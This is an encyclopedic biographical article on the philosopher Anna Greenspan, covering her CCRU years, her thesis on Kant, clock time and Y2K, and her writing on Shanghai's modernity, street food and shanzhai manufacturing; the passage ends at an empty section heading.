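# Anna Greenspan: philosopher of time, technology and China

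## Who is Anna Greenspan, and what posts has she held?

Anna Greenspan is a philosopher and media theorist who has worked in Shanghai since the early 2000s. She is Associate Professor of Contemporary Global Media at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university within New York University's network, and directs its Center for AI and Culture. She was a founding member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of theorists associated with accelerationism that formed at the University of Warwick in 1995 and soon worked outside the university. She also co-edited *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025), a collection on China and the history and future of AI, with Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology and design, and Bogna Konior, a media theorist at NYU Shanghai.

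Accelerationism is a family of views rather than a single doctrine. Accelerationists hold that people should speed up or follow through the changes that capitalism and technology drive, not try to slow them. Those on the left hope to move beyond capitalism this way, while others are happy for capitalism to do the accelerating. Accounts of the subject usually start with the 1990s writing of Nick Land, a philosopher who taught at Warwick and belonged to the CCRU. Years later he and Greenspan edited a city guide, *Urbanatomy: Shanghai 2008*.

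Greenspan trained in continental philosophy, the tradition that runs from Immanuel Kant through mainly German and French thinkers, including Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. English-speaking philosophers usually contrast it with analytic philosophy, which developed around logic and the close study of language. The distinction matters little at the NYU Shanghai Center for AI and Culture, where she now works, because researchers there draw on both traditions and on Chinese and Indian philosophy.

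### From Toronto to McMaster

Greenspan grew up in Canada, according to NYU's *Professor Anna Greenspan*, a profile from August 2021. Most of the dates here come from her *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to about 2024. She took her BA at the University of Toronto (1990–1994), with first-class honours in philosophy and cinema studies. She then went to England for a master's degree in continental philosophy at Warwick (1995–1996), which she earned with distinction, and stayed for a doctorate (1997–2000). Her CV gives the doctorate's field as "Philosophy & Cybernetic Culture", while her NYU Shanghai directory entry, *Anna Greenspan*, lists it as philosophy in one line and continental philosophy in another. Her thesis, on capitalism and time, was published as a book in 2023.

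Warwick's philosophy department gave her a bursary of £5,000 over four years, and she held an Overseas Research Studentship, a British award for foreign research students, worth £15,200. She was also an adjunct lecturer there and taught a course called "Premillennial Tensions: Introduction to Postmodernism".

In 1999, before finishing her doctorate, she won a $10,000 research fellowship from the Shastri Indo-Canadian Institute, which supports academic exchange between India and Canada. The fellowship is the earliest entry on her CV related to India. Her first book, published in 2005, is about the country's IT industry.

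She then worked as an instructor at the Taiwan Stock Exchange in Taipei from 2000 to 2001. She lists no course title or subject for the job, so it is unclear what she taught or to whom.

She then returned to Canada on a two-year, $60,000 postdoctoral fellowship from the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which she held at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. There she taught "Introduction to Computing in the Humanities" and, some twenty years before NYU Shanghai had a center for machine intelligence, a course on the philosophy and history of computing subtitled "Thinking Machines". In late 2003 she worked as a researcher for McMaster's MA in Digital Society, and from 2003 to 2005 she was a research associate on a project about globalization and autonomy. Her two chapters on those themes, one about autonomy and markets and the other about intellectual property, appeared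 in 2010 and 2011.

### The move to Shanghai

Greenspan gives no date in her CV for her move to Shanghai, and other sources conflict slightly. According to the introduction to SHINE's *Author sees Shanghai as a force of change in the future*, a 2014 *Shanghai Daily* interview, she arrived twelve years earlier, which would be 2002. But she held the McMaster fellowship in 2002 and was still affiliated with McMaster at the end of 2003. The earliest firm evidence of her working in Shanghai is from March 2004, when the *Shanghai Star* published her articles "Unnatural Experiences" on the 8th and "Restoring Urban Memories" on the 11th. She began teaching at the Shanghai Center for Administrators the same year.

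Both dates may be right. Greenspan was already teaching in Shanghai before her research post at McMaster ended in 2005, so she evidently did not have to be in Hamilton to hold it. The same could have been true of part of the fellowship. The reporter may instead have counted from a first visit. An endorser on Hurst's page for her 2014 book, *Shanghai Future*, credits her with more than a decade in the city, which fits 2002 easily, though early 2004 is just possible. It is safest to say that she first came around 2002 and had settled into work there by the spring of 2004.

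Greenspan told the *Shanghai Daily* that before she arrived in Shanghai, she knew little about the city and expected a more extreme Hong Kong. She found leafy streets, neighborhood parks and coffee shops. "This isn't what brought me to Shanghai, but it is why I stayed," she said. She later told NYU that she came because of an interest in the future, which had led her to Asian cities and new technologies.

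She taught "Topics in Western Civilization" at the Shanghai Center for Administrators until 2007 or 2008 (both years appear in her CV, in different lists). She also wrote a good deal of journalism for *Asia Times*, *The Globalist* and other publications. In December 2007 she and the vice chief of Luwan, then a district of central Shanghai, spoke at the district government about outsourcing and India's experience of it. She lists no university post from 2005, when the McMaster project ended, until 2009.

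### Posts at NYU

Greenspan began working for New York University in 2009, before NYU Shanghai had its own students. She was an adjunct professor at NYU's study-away site in Shanghai, which hosted students spending part of their degree abroad. She taught her longest-running course there, "Shanghai: Global Connections", from fall 2009 to spring 2014, and from 2010 she also taught a seminar for students doing internships and fieldwork.

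In 2013 she became a clinical assistant professor at NYU Shanghai. American universities use "clinical" for full-time posts that centre on teaching. She moved to an assistant professorship in Contemporary Global Media in 2016. Her CV lists that post as ending in 2022 and gives associate professor as her current position, so she was promoted in or around that year.

Since 2013 she has done much of her teaching in Interactive Media Arts (IMA), a programme whose students build things with digital technology and study how these affect people and cities. It is modelled on the Interactive Telecommunications Program in New York, which Red Burns founded at NYU in 1979. The Shanghai programme began in 2013, and NYU now counts it among the most popular on that campus. Students take electives in art, design, the humanities and computing, then spend two semesters on a capstone that combines their own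 media project with a research essay.

Greenspan taught "What is New Media?", a course on the theory and history of the field, in this largely practical programme in the spring of 2023 and again in the fall of 2024. NYU's *Interactive Media Arts (BS)*, which sets out the current rules, lists it as the required foundation course, after which students choose among three practical courses. An older description, NYU Shanghai's *Interactive Media Arts*, required every student to take two practical foundation courses instead, one in electronics, fabrication and programming and the other in making multimedia for the web.

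She was also the programme's assistant director in spring 2016 and its associate director from fall 2018 to spring 2019, and she served on its hiring committee and later its strategic planning committee. She taught the capstone from 2016 to 2022. In summer 2021 she taught thesis students on NYU's low-residency master's degree, which launched in 2019 and combines online terms with short stays in New York, Berlin and Shanghai. Marcela Godoy, an artist on the faculty, now heads the area.

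### What she teaches

Greenspan lists "Philosophy of Technology" for four terms between 2016 and 2024. A registration page, NYU's *Philosophy of Technology*, adds a fifth, the spring of 2023, when she taught it with the philosopher Brad Weslake. The subtitle is "Thinking Machines", as it was at McMaster. The course covers artificial intelligence, robots, cyborgs, automation and science fiction, and its stated aim is to train students to think philosophically about an increasingly intimate relationship with machines. She and Weslake had shared an $8,000 stipend in the spring of 2016 for team-teaching a course on minds, machines and bodies. That autumn she also taught "Science Fiction Cinema: AI".

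"Chinese Cyberculture", which she taught from 2013 to 2015, is more concrete. The catalogue entry in NYU's *Media, Culture, & Communication (MCC-SHU)* names no instructor, but it gives an idea of the content: censorship and the people who live with it online, the companies that dominate the Chinese internet economy, the history of the electronics industry, and gaming and internet addiction. The themes connecting these topics include protectionism, the nature of innovation and, again, the growing intimacy of people and machines.

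Other courses study the city itself. In her 2017 course, *Street Life & Street Food in the 21st Century City*, students used digital mapping software to chart Shanghai's *xiao chi*, small snacks sold from tiny shops and mobile stands. She used the maps to introduce an argument about modernization and the story that planners and economists tend to tell of urban progress. In an earlier version of the course, students took video cameras into the markets and interviewed vendors and customers. The largest grant listed in her CV, by a wide margin, also supported work on urban food. She held the $149,700 grant with Krishnendu Ray and Mark Swislocki from 2016 to 2018, and it paid for a networked laboratory on the subject.

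Greenspan told the *Shanghai Daily* in 2014 that the loss of street markets saddened her. She later wrote in *Anna Greenspan*, a note to capstone students, that much of the street trade had gone and that her project would turn to food delivery apps. In 2020 she taught a course called "Mobile Food as Media Infrastructure". Her move from street markets to apps is a fair example of how her interests develop, since she sees both the food cart and the delivery app as part of the question of how a city feeds itself and through what channels.

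Greenspan's course "The Cultivated City" draws on her work on Chinese thought. She taught it in 2018, 2019 and 2021 with Francesca Tarocco, a scholar of Chinese religion and culture. NYU Shanghai describes the class as using the idea of cultivation in Chinese cultural history to study Shanghai's past and future ecology. Students went on field trips, made maps and audio and video pieces about architects and artists who work with the tradition, and in one term helped to plan a garden for the university's new campus. The course was part of Zaanheh, a larger project on the natural history of Shanghai that follows the example of Eric Sanderson's reconstruction of Manhattan's ecology as Henry Hudson found it in 1609. In 2021 Greenspan and a faculty committee won a $20,000 university grant for the garden. It has continued since the class ended, and her CV lists her as chair of the committee that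 looks after it. On her website, Greenspan says she is currently studying gardens around the world for a project on the "Nature of Artifice".

### Her present titles

In July 2026, the staff list in the NYU Shanghai Center for AI and Culture's *People* gave Anna Greenspan's posts as director of the Center and Associate Professor of Contemporary Global Media. This is the newest of several NYU biographies, which differ because parts of the university update them at different speeds. The university directory lists the same professorship but not the directorship. It also lists her as a Global Network Associate Professor, a title that ties her to NYU beyond Shanghai. Her CV places that appointment in Media, Culture, and Communication in New York, and NYU Steinhardt's *Faculty* lists her among that department's affiliates.

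Some NYU Shanghai pages still give her old rank of assistant professor. In May 2026, NYU Shanghai's *Faculty*, the IMA staff list, listed her as an associate professor in Shanghai and, in the same line, a Global Network *Assistant* Professor, apparently because only one title had been updated. The biography in NYU Shanghai Center for Global Asia's *Anna Greenspan* still lists her as an assistant professor and gives her 2014 book on Shanghai as her latest.

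Bratton, who came to NYU Shanghai as a visiting professor, directed the Center when it was new, according to the course announcement NYU Shanghai's *The Artificial*. Greenspan helped organize the launch event in October 2021 and was calling herself co-director by about 2024. By July 2026 she was the only person under the heading "Director", and Bratton was an external affiliate.

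## What did she do and argue at Warwick?

Greenspan came to Warwick in 1995, just as the CCRU was forming. The music journalist Simon Reynolds told the group's story in *Renegade Academia* (1999), drawing on interviews with its members and university staff. Warwick had recruited Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and culture at the University of Birmingham, as a research fellow, with the prospect of her own research centre. Plant brought many of her Birmingham students, and from October 1995 they worked out of the philosophy department while they waited for the CCRU to become independent.

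Plant, Land and the students mixed cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, with chaos theory, Deleuze and Guattari, science fiction and jungle, a fast British dance music. The department had expected something like internet studies. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the paperwork for the centre had gone through. Land directed the unit for its last official year, and the members moved to an office above The Body Shop in Leamington Spa, a few miles away.

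Andrew Benjamin, who directed graduate studies in philosophy, told Reynolds that the university had never approved the centre, so officially the CCRU had never existed, although there was a door with its name on it about 50 metres from his own. Members suspected a plot against them, which Benjamin denied. He also supervised Greenspan's doctoral thesis, *Capitalism's Transcendental Time Machine* (2000), in which she thanks both him and the CCRU, so she evidently got on with both sides.

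### Her part in the group

In February 1996, while still a master's student, Greenspan helped to organise Afro-Futures, a seminar with the music critic Kodwo Eshun as guest of honour. In May she worked on Virtual Futures, a conference that mixed DJ sets with talks by theorists and science-fiction writers, and gave a talk called "Flee Control" there with the group. She also helped to organise the Virotechnics conference in Wolverhampton. Her CV dates it to October 1997 in one list and October 1998 in another. Reynolds gives October 1997, which must be right, because he met the group in its third year and the members re-enacted a piece from the conference for him.

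She began publishing with the CCRU in 1998. The whole group wrote "Flatlines" for the journal *Pli*, and she wrote "Amphibious Maidens" with Luciana Parisi and Suzanne Livingston for *Abstract Culture*, which the CCRU published itself in bundles of five short monographs. In February and March 1999 the group took over an arts centre in Vauxhall, London, for an event called Syzygy, where Greenspan spoke on "Lemurian Hyperstition". (Lemuria is a lost continent that a Victorian zoologist proposed and occultists later adopted.) From 2000 to 2001 she and the group wrote the Cyberhype column in *Mute*, a magazine about digital culture.

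She kept working with the CCRU after finishing at Warwick. They appeared together at a Rotterdam festival in November 2000 and in Toronto on Halloween 2001. She co-edited *Ccru: Writings 1997–2003* (2015) and has continued to write with Livingston and Land. Because so much of the CCRU's work was collective, it is hard to say which of the group's ideas were hers.

Reynolds's article quotes Greenspan briefly on "Gothic Materialism", the members' name for cultural activity that flirts with inorganic matter and the border between life and death. She pointed out to Reynolds that there is iron in the earth's core and in blood, and said the goal was to "hook up with the Earth's metal plasma core". She identified this core with the body without organs, a phrase that Deleuze and Guattari took from the playwright Antonin Artaud and used for matter not yet organised into parts with fixed functions.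 She said the group took the body without organs as "an ethical injunction", something to aim for. The article does not include any explanation from her of how anyone would do this.

She was more down to earth about drugs, telling him that abuse led to a "crash-and-burn" syndrome and that the group cared more about building plateaus of intensity that could last. "Plateau", another of Deleuze and Guattari's words, means a state of intensity that holds steady without building to a climax. The idea became important in her thesis.

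### Hyperstition and "inevitabilism"

Hyperstition was the CCRU's word for a fiction or expectation that helps to make itself real because people act as if it were true or about to be. William Gibson's science fiction helped make "cyberspace" real in this way by introducing the word to programmers and investors in the 1980s, before there was much for it to describe.

So far this is a self-fulfilling prophecy, like a rumour of a bank failure that sends customers to empty their accounts. The CCRU went further and wrote as if the finished thing reached back in time to cause its own beginnings. In an email to Reynolds, the members said their unit had "retrochronically" triggered itself from October 1995. Land called capitalism an invasion from the future, set off by an artificial intelligence to get itself built. One can accept that expectations shape what happens and still think that causes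 come before their effects. The title of Greenspan's Syzygy talk, which is all her CV gives, does not show how much of the CCRU's stronger idea she accepted.

The group's politics rested on a similar idea of a process already under way. In their 1992 essay "Cyberpositive", Plant and Land had praised positive feedback, which amplifies a change instead of correcting it as a thermostat does. They welcomed the power of markets to upset systems of control. Members of the CCRU favoured street markets and small traders over top-down corporate capitalism, but they rejected the idea that the left should slow things down.

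Judith Williamson, a cultural historian at Middlesex University who had argued with them in public several times, called this "inevitabilism". She told Reynolds that talk of the flows of capital lets people avoid moral judgment, and that most of those flows do harm. She said it also ignores human will, although history is full of acts of courage and altruism.

Reynolds took the group's answer from Plant's book *Zeros + Ones* (1997). Plant wrote that "Nothing takes the credit—or the blame" for either runaway change or attempts to regulate it. She accepted that political struggles had played a part, but thought cultures were far too complex to attribute their changes to people trying to cause or prevent them. This is a fair point about who controls history, but it doesn't answer Williamson's moral objection, because people can be responsible for their part in something that nobody controls.

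Williamson also accused the group of using chaos theory only as a source of metaphors. Steve Goodman, another member, replied that their analysis was materialist and that the same patterns really do recur at geological, oceanic and social scales. He didn't address the charge about agency. Reynolds records no reply from Greenspan to either charge.

### Kant and the clock

Greenspan's thesis, finished in September 2000, is far more orderly than the CCRU's collective writing. In it she tries to connect the philosophy of time with the history of timekeeping, starting with the ancient view that Kant overturned. For Plato, time was the moving image of eternity, and people saw it in the turning of the heavens. Time and movement were the same thing, and whatever lay outside time was changeless and divine.

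In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant separated time from movement. He argued that things change in time, but time itself does not change. We can imagine time with nothing in it, but everything we experience is in time. He concluded that time is transcendental, meaning that it is one of the conditions that make experience possible and not something we could have learned by observing the sky.

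Greenspan, following Deleuze, thinks commentators have missed the most important part of Kant's revolution, his new idea of time. On her reading, this idea comes first, and time produces the subject's inner life, not the other way round. Commentators usually present the revolution as one about the human mind, which makes the world conform to it instead of conforming to the world. Greenspan points out that Kant compared himself to Copernicus, who moved humanity away from the centre, while the usual reading has Kant putting it back.

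She then argues that clockmakers, railway companies and lenders had been making a similar change in practice. All timekeeping needs a beat and a count. A calendar takes its beat from the earth's rotation and counts the days in cycles that never quite fit together. Twelve lunar months of 29.5 days come to 354 days, but a solar year is just over 365, so calendar makers have to add days or months to keep the two aligned. Each date also has its own season, weekday and perhaps festival.

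A mechanical clock generates its own beat, and its hours are all the same length. European clockmakers achieved this in the late thirteenth or early fourteenth century with the verge and foliot escapement, a small metal lever that regulates the turning of a toothed wheel. Earlier clocks had mostly kept hours that were longer in summer and shorter in winter. Since 1967 the official second has been 9,192,631,770 oscillations of a caesium atom. Scientists now use atomic clocks to measure irregularities in the earth's rotation, which was once the standard for measuring time.

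Time zones spread this uniform time around the world. When every town kept its own time, railway timetables were nearly impossible. To coordinate rail traffic, planners in North America devised 24 zones, each 15 degrees wide and an hour apart. In 1884 a conference in Washington chose Greenwich as the prime meridian, which gave the world a common line to count from, and countries adopted the zones separately over the following decades. Greenspan discusses Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a foreign official orders an attack on the Greenwich observatory to strike at the heart of the bourgeoisie. Conrad thought the plan absurd, but Greenspan considers its reasoning sound, even though she thinks the bombing was ill advised.

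Greenspan also takes up the saying that time is money. Marx measured the value of goods by the hours of labour in them, which is clock time. Greenspan gives more weight to the Austrian economist Eugen Böhm-Bawerk, who considered when the labour takes place as well as how long it lasts. People who fetch water from the river have it at once. If they build a pipe instead, they get more water for less work, but only later, and somebody has to support them until then. Most people value goods now more than the same goods next year, so whoever advances the money can charge interest. A clock does not show the year, so an economy that runs on credit also needs the calendar.

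Greenspan suggests that Kant got his idea of time from the clocks around him. She repeats the story that his neighbours in Königsberg set their watches by his afternoon walk, and notes that Geneva adopted mean time in 1780, the year before the *Critique*. This evidence is thin. She concedes that Thomas De Quincey, one of her sources for Kant's habits, mixed fact with fiction. Kant could also have got the idea from a book, since Isaac Newton had separated time from motion in print in 1687. Elsewhere she says, more carefully, that Kant's philosophy is not simply a result of living with capitalist time. She shows a good resemblance between his idea and clock time, but not that one came from the other.

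### Chronos and Aeon

Kant would not have accepted even a close link. He thought history consists of things that happen in time, so it cannot explain time itself. Marx, by contrast, thought history produces the basic forms of thought. On Greenspan's reading, he would say that Kant mistook the individual of capitalist society for the human subject in general. But she thinks Marx has no answer to Kant's point that historical change cannot have produced time, because all such change already takes place in time.

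Michel Foucault's work is more useful to Greenspan. In *Discipline and Punish* he sets a public execution beside a prison timetable from less than a century later, and treats the change as a sudden break in how power works. But, as he admitted, he does not explain how such breaks happen.

For that she turns to Deleuze and Guattari's two-volume *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*. Like Kant, they ask what produces experience, but they place its production in the material world rather than the mind. They also distinguish two kinds of time. Chronos is time as a sequence of measured moments, which add up in the way that three ten-minute waits make half an hour. Aeon is the time of events that cannot be placed at one moment and are always both already past and still to come. Greenspan explains Aeon through intensities such as temperature. She uses an example from a lecture by Deleuze, who points out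 that a heat of 30 degrees is not three heats of 10 degrees added together. Likewise, an event in Aeon is not made of successive moments that can be added up.

In a footnote she compares Chronos and Aeon with two of the infinities described by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Chronos is like the whole numbers, which go on for ever but can be counted one by one. Aeon is like the continuum, the larger infinity of points between any two places on a line. The comparison is limited, because points on a line still come in order, as moments in Chronos do. Dividing time more finely does not produce an event that has no place in time.

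Aeon also plays the role that eternity played for Plato. It is outside measured time, but it is not a perfect world above this one. Greenspan argues that some events happen *to* time as well as in it. The making of capitalist clock time is one, because it belongs to the history of technology and also changes what time is. With Aeon, she no longer has to separate the two as Kant's division required.

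It is less clear that Aeon explains the change. Greenspan faults Foucault for not showing how the breaks he describes come about, and one could make much the same criticism of her. Calling the change Aeonic does not explain why the mechanical clock appeared in Europe when it did, or how a new machine could alter the conditions of all experience. She applies the idea in her last chapter, on the millennium bug.

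### The millennium bug

Early programmers had very little memory to work with, so they stored only the last two digits of a year and wrote programs that treated the first two as "19". This worked until the end of 1999, when 99 + 1 would come out as 00 and the computer would treat the year as 1900. A bank's program that subtracted 95 from 00 to find the age of an account opened in 1995 would get minus 95 years instead of five. By the late 1990s people feared for payrolls, pensions, air traffic control, power plants and weapons. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong when the date changed at midnight on 31 December 1999.

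Most people concluded that Y2K had been a non-event, and Greenspan thought this made it philosophically interesting. She asks when it took place. It could have been when programmers first chose two digits, in the early 1990s when institutions recognized the problem, or in 1999 at the height of the panic. Nothing occurred at the one moment everyone had marked in advance, yet Y2K had enormous effects. She concludes that it was an event in Aeon, a "virtual catastrophe" that was real without ever becoming actual. It had a date but no climax, like Deleuze and Guattari's plateaus.

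She also reads Y2K as a case of the future acting on the present, since a possible future disaster was already drawing in money and labour. She calls it a "retrochronic bomb", using the same unusual word as the CCRU's email to Reynolds, and links it to a passage in which Deleuze and Guattari write about reverse causality in physics and biology.

The spending has a much simpler explanation. Programmers understood the arithmetic and worked out what might go wrong. Their forecasts frightened managers and governments, who paid for repairs. The faulty code, the forecasts and the fear all existed before the money was spent, so nothing had to travel back from the year 2000. There was no catastrophe that could have acted from the future, and the spending would have been the same if there had been one, since nobody approving it in 1998 could know what would happen.

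Greenspan could reply that she never said there was an actual one, only that the possibility had effects. But a possibility leads people to spend money only if they believe in it, and they held that belief in the 1990s. She reports that financial institutions simulated "time-travel" in the summer of 1999 to test their systems, but they too were using a model of the future that already existed. Her argument from dates has a similar weakness, since nobody can name the day on which the Industrial Revolution happened either, and historians don't need a second kind of time to study it.

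The plain account also includes the people Williamson thought the CCRU left out, namely the programmers who chose to write years with two digits and the others who chose to pay for four.

Greenspan considers ordinary explanations in her conclusion. Some glitches occurred, so there was a real fault. But Russia and China seemed to have done little about it and had no more trouble than the United States or Britain, which makes it very unlikely, she says, that the repairs had prevented a disaster. She finds the other explanation she weighs, a conspiracy by the computer industry, even less believable. She mentions that some people thought the risk exaggerated, but does not follow up the obvious compromise, in which the fault was real, the repairs fixed much of it, and the forecasts were too gloomy about the rest. Countries that relied less on computers may have had less to fix.

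The argument still makes a good, more modest point, which is that in an economy that runs on credit and insurance, expectations about a date can cost more than anything that happens on it. Böhm-Bawerk had already shown, in his account of interest, how a difference between now and later can have a price. With Y2K, the same thing happened on a huge scale because of a date format.

This sounds a lot like hyperstition, but the word does not appear in the chapters on capitalism, Aeon and Y2K, or in the introduction or conclusion. Greenspan knew the word, because she had used it in the title of her Syzygy talk the year before. She may have thought it unsuitable for examiners, or she may have seen that it did not fit. A hyperstition makes itself real, but the predicted collapse did not happen. If the repairs worked, Y2K was closer to the opposite, a prediction that failed because people believed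 it.

Greenspan discusses artificial intelligence in a footnote to the same chapter. Around the millennium, newspapers were predicting intelligent clothes and robot vacuum cleaners for the year 3000, as if the future would be the present with better gadgets. Greenspan thought Bill Joy was "much closer to the mark" in warning that AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering would converge and produce unpredictable mutations. (She calls him the CEO of Sun Microsystems, but he was its co-founder and chief scientist.) She doesn't mention in the footnote that Joy also wanted scientists to give up some of this research.

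### The 2023 edition

Miskatonic Virtual University Press published Greenspan's thesis as a book, *Capitalism's Transcendental Time Machine*, in 2023. The small publisher is named after the university in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Greenspan approved the project and found the original Word file on an old hard drive. The editor, Peter Heft, tidied the punctuation, moved the references into endnotes and added an index, but did not change the argument. He also found that a remark on Descartes she had credited to Deleuze came from an essay by Land.

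Wassim Alsindi, Max Hampshire and Paul Seidler, who wrote the foreword, call her style "concise, measured, and didactic" compared with the CCRU's wilder writing, and think her thesis makes the group's other texts easier to follow. They also apply her ideas to Bitcoin. The summary on Greenspan's website, under the title *Capitalism's Transcendental Time Machine*, still presents Y2K as an Aeonic "(non)event".

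## What has she written about India, Shanghai and wireless technology?

Indian software companies did much of the repair work on the millennium bug. The contracts helped build an outsourcing industry that was still growing fast when Greenspan published her first book, *India and the IT Revolution: Networks of Globalization*, in 2005. As the subtitle suggests, she was interested in the industry as a case of globalization. In February 2006 she published an article in *Asia Times* called "China's Hardware. India's Software". After that she wrote mostly about China.

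### A modernity remade

For much of the twentieth century, people in the West expected the city of the future to have flying cars, robot servants and walkways between towers. Few still do, but Shanghai was building something rather like it when Greenspan wrote *Shanghai Future: Modernity Remade* (2014). According to her publisher, Hurst, she thinks the resemblance is superficial and that Shanghai, as it modernizes, is changing what it means to be modern. She rejects the explanation that China was going through a stage that Europe and America had already finished.

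She begins her case with the city's history, told in an extract from the book for The Globalist's *Shanghai* (2014), a series of short articles. Shanghai had gas lighting in 1865, telephones in 1881 and electricity in 1882. In the 1920s and 1930s it was a centre of jazz and art deco, with large foreign communities and migrants from all over China. The Japanese invasion and then the Communist revolution ended this. When Deng Xiaoping began opening the economy in 1978, he left Shanghai out until 1992 because it was too important to experiment on. Pudong, across the river from the old centre, was then farms and factories, but within twenty years it had one of the densest clusters of skyscrapers in the world.

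Greenspan thinks Shanghai is resuming a modern life of its own that events had interrupted, rather than copying the West and following New York some decades behind. She calls this a "temporal spiral", in which the future city reaches back to the past to build itself in the present. Taken literally, this has the same problem as her account of Y2K. A sensible reading is that planners and developers knew the old Shanghai from its buildings and photographs, and borrowed from it when they imagined the new one.

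That shows the city was doing more than imitating foreigners, but not that it was independent of them. Foreigners governed much of central Shanghai in the 1920s, and both jazz and art deco came from abroad, so reviving the Shanghai of that period partly means reviving a Western city. Greenspan also exaggerates when she says almost all modern technologies came to Asia through Shanghai. India had a railway in 1853, more than twenty years before Shanghai.

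On the publisher's page, the musician and theorist Steve Goodman praises her for challenging the idea that modernization must mean westernization. All the comments there are favourable, and several come from people who had worked with her. Goodman was in the CCRU, the sociologist James Farrer wrote an article with her in 2014, and the historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom had co-edited two books that include chapters by her.

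### Skyscrapers and street markets

Her stronger evidence comes from how Shanghai works today. In *The Power of Spectacle* (2012), an article she wrote while working on the book, Greenspan accepts that planners designed Pudong to be looked at. In 1993 the government announced an international competition for Pudong's financial district, and four teams, including those of Richard Rogers and Toyo Ito, submitted detailed plans. Officials rejected them all and gave the job to a local institute, which borrowed from many of the foreign designs. The competition was still useful because the city could put the famous architects' drawings in its brochures.

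The economist Milton Friedman called Pudong a "statist monument for a dead pharaoh". Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, argued that small rural businesses had driven China's growth in the 1980s, and that in the 1990s the state began to favour its own large companies and foreign investors, with Shanghai as the model. He called the city "the world's most successful Potemkin metropolis", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

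Greenspan doesn't dispute the change in policy, but she replies that Huang's two Chinas exist side by side, since many of the rural entrepreneurs have moved to the city and now trade in its streets. She takes this picture from the historian Fernand Braudel, who distinguished capitalism, by which he meant monopolies and big companies with state privileges, from the market economy of small traders underneath it. Braudel thought that new ideas tended to come from the lower level and that big capital sooner or later took them over.

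This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is nothing behind the skyline, but it is less effective against Huang. He was complaining about which businesses the state helps, and a migrant who sells stockings from a cart until an inspector arrives is not much evidence against him.

Her best example is the city's DVD shops. Before the World Expo of 2010, officials ran a well-publicized campaign against piracy. Shop owners filled the front of their shops with sweaters, bags or a few legal films, put in false doors and kept selling pirated films in the back. This was widely known, but officials saved face and customers got their films. When Expo ended, the owners took the false walls down. Some street vendors had a similar understanding with the *chengguan*, the inspectors who were supposed to clear them away. The vendors knew the inspectors' hours, moved aside for the patrol and came back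 when the inspectors went to eat.

Greenspan concludes that spectacle can protect the street, because officials who care about the surface may leave alone what is behind it. She traces this tolerance to Chinese philosophy. Plato imagined prisoners in a cave who mistake shadows for reality, and wanted the philosopher to get out into the light. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, a man dreams he is a butterfly, and on waking he cannot tell whether he is a butterfly dreaming of being a man, but does not much mind. Yin and yang, originally the shady and sunny sides of a mountain, give rise to each other, so darkness has no special connection with falsehood.

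The contrast is too neat. She says China invented gunpowder and used it only for fireworks, which she takes as evidence of its love of show, but Chinese armies were using gunpowder weapons long before Europeans had guns. China also had critics of display, such as the ancient philosopher Mozi, who condemned lavish funerals and musical performances. Greenspan herself notes that Pudong's planners admired the monumental building they had seen in Europe, especially La Défense in Paris. False shopfronts don't need a Daoist explanation either, since American bars had them during Prohibition.

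She acknowledges that inspectors have beaten vendors badly enough to cause brain damage, and that the obscurity that protects noodle stalls also protects corrupt officials. She gives less weight to the fact that vendors have this freedom only while officials choose to ignore them.

### Moveable Feasts

Greenspan also studied the vendors at first hand through Moveable Feasts, the project behind her street-food courses, which she co-founded. In 2015 ChinaFile described her as working to preserve Shanghai's street food. She published her reflections on the project in the journal *Food, Culture & Society* in 2017.

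In an extract on the underground economy for The Globalist's *Shanghai* (2014) series, Greenspan argues that street food matters to a theory of the modern city because it helped to make the new Shanghai, rather than being left over from the old one. Under the planned economy, people could not eat without ration tokens from the state, and she argues that the lack of an open food market did more than anything else to keep them where they were. Once anyone with money could buy a meal, people could move to the city, and many migrants made a living there by selling the food of their home regions.

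"More than anything else" is hard to establish, because China's household registration system also kept rural people out of urban jobs, housing and schools. Food was probably one barrier among several. But Greenspan has found a real connection between a breakfast stall and the largest migration in history, which economists would miss if they counted only towers and foreign investment.

Shanghai has ended up with less room for street life than Greenspan described in the hopeful part of her argument. When she wrote about spectacle in 2012, Wujiang Road, once one of the best places in the city for street food, had already filled up with fast-food chains. The wider loss of street trade that she described to her NYU Shanghai students came later. This does not refute her, because she had said only that the skyline and the street *could* coexist if officials allowed it.

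### Shanzhai and Hacked Matter

She found another kind of bottom-up business in shanzhai, Chinese manufacturing that copies existing products, especially electronics, but also produces new designs. The word means "mountain stronghold" and suggests bandits. According to NYU Shanghai, she co-founded the Shanghai Studies Society, which put on talks and conferences about the city, and Hacked Matter, a research group on do-it-yourself and shanzhai manufacturing.

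Her colleagues in Hacked Matter included Silvia Lindtner, an ethnographer of technology, and David Li. In 2010, Li and others opened XinCheJian in Shanghai. It was China's first hackerspace, a shared workshop for hardware and software enthusiasts, and Lindtner wrote about it in *Remaking Creativity & Innovation* (2012). Hacked Matter held two symposia in 2013, the first partly in Shenzhen, the centre of the electronics trade. Greenspan, Lindtner and Li then wrote three pieces together, including "Designed in Shenzhen" (2015), an ethnographic paper on the manufacturers.

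In *Shanghai and Disruptive Innovation* (The Globalist, 2014), another extract from her book, Greenspan explains how the copying began. Around 2005 the Taiwanese company MediaTek released a chip that made mobile phones much cheaper and simpler to produce. Small factories could now build phones without paying for research, and in 2007 regulators stopped requiring a licence.

The factories soon worked so fast that they ran out of new big-brand models to copy and had to come up with their own. Agents and customers also told them directly what people wanted. Buyers in rural India could get a cheap jewelled phone that displayed pictures of local gods, and fans of Barack Obama could get one with his smiling face.

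Of her examples, this one best supports the idea that Shanghai and China are remaking modernity. The manufacturers started by copying foreign products and later designed for people whom foreign companies had ignored. Greenspan compares them to the entrepreneurs in Joseph Schumpeter's theory of "creative destruction", who upset established businesses from the edges of the economy.

She also predicted that Apple would keep the top of the market and that "Shanzhai will take care of the rest." This was about half right. Nokia sold its phone business in 2014, and Chinese companies now make a large share of the world's cheap phones. But the successful ones, such as Xiaomi and Transsion, are big brands with their own research departments. Samsung is also still one of the largest phone makers. The success of these big brands fits Braudel's expectation that big capital would take over the discoveries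 of small traders.

### Writing with Livingston and Land

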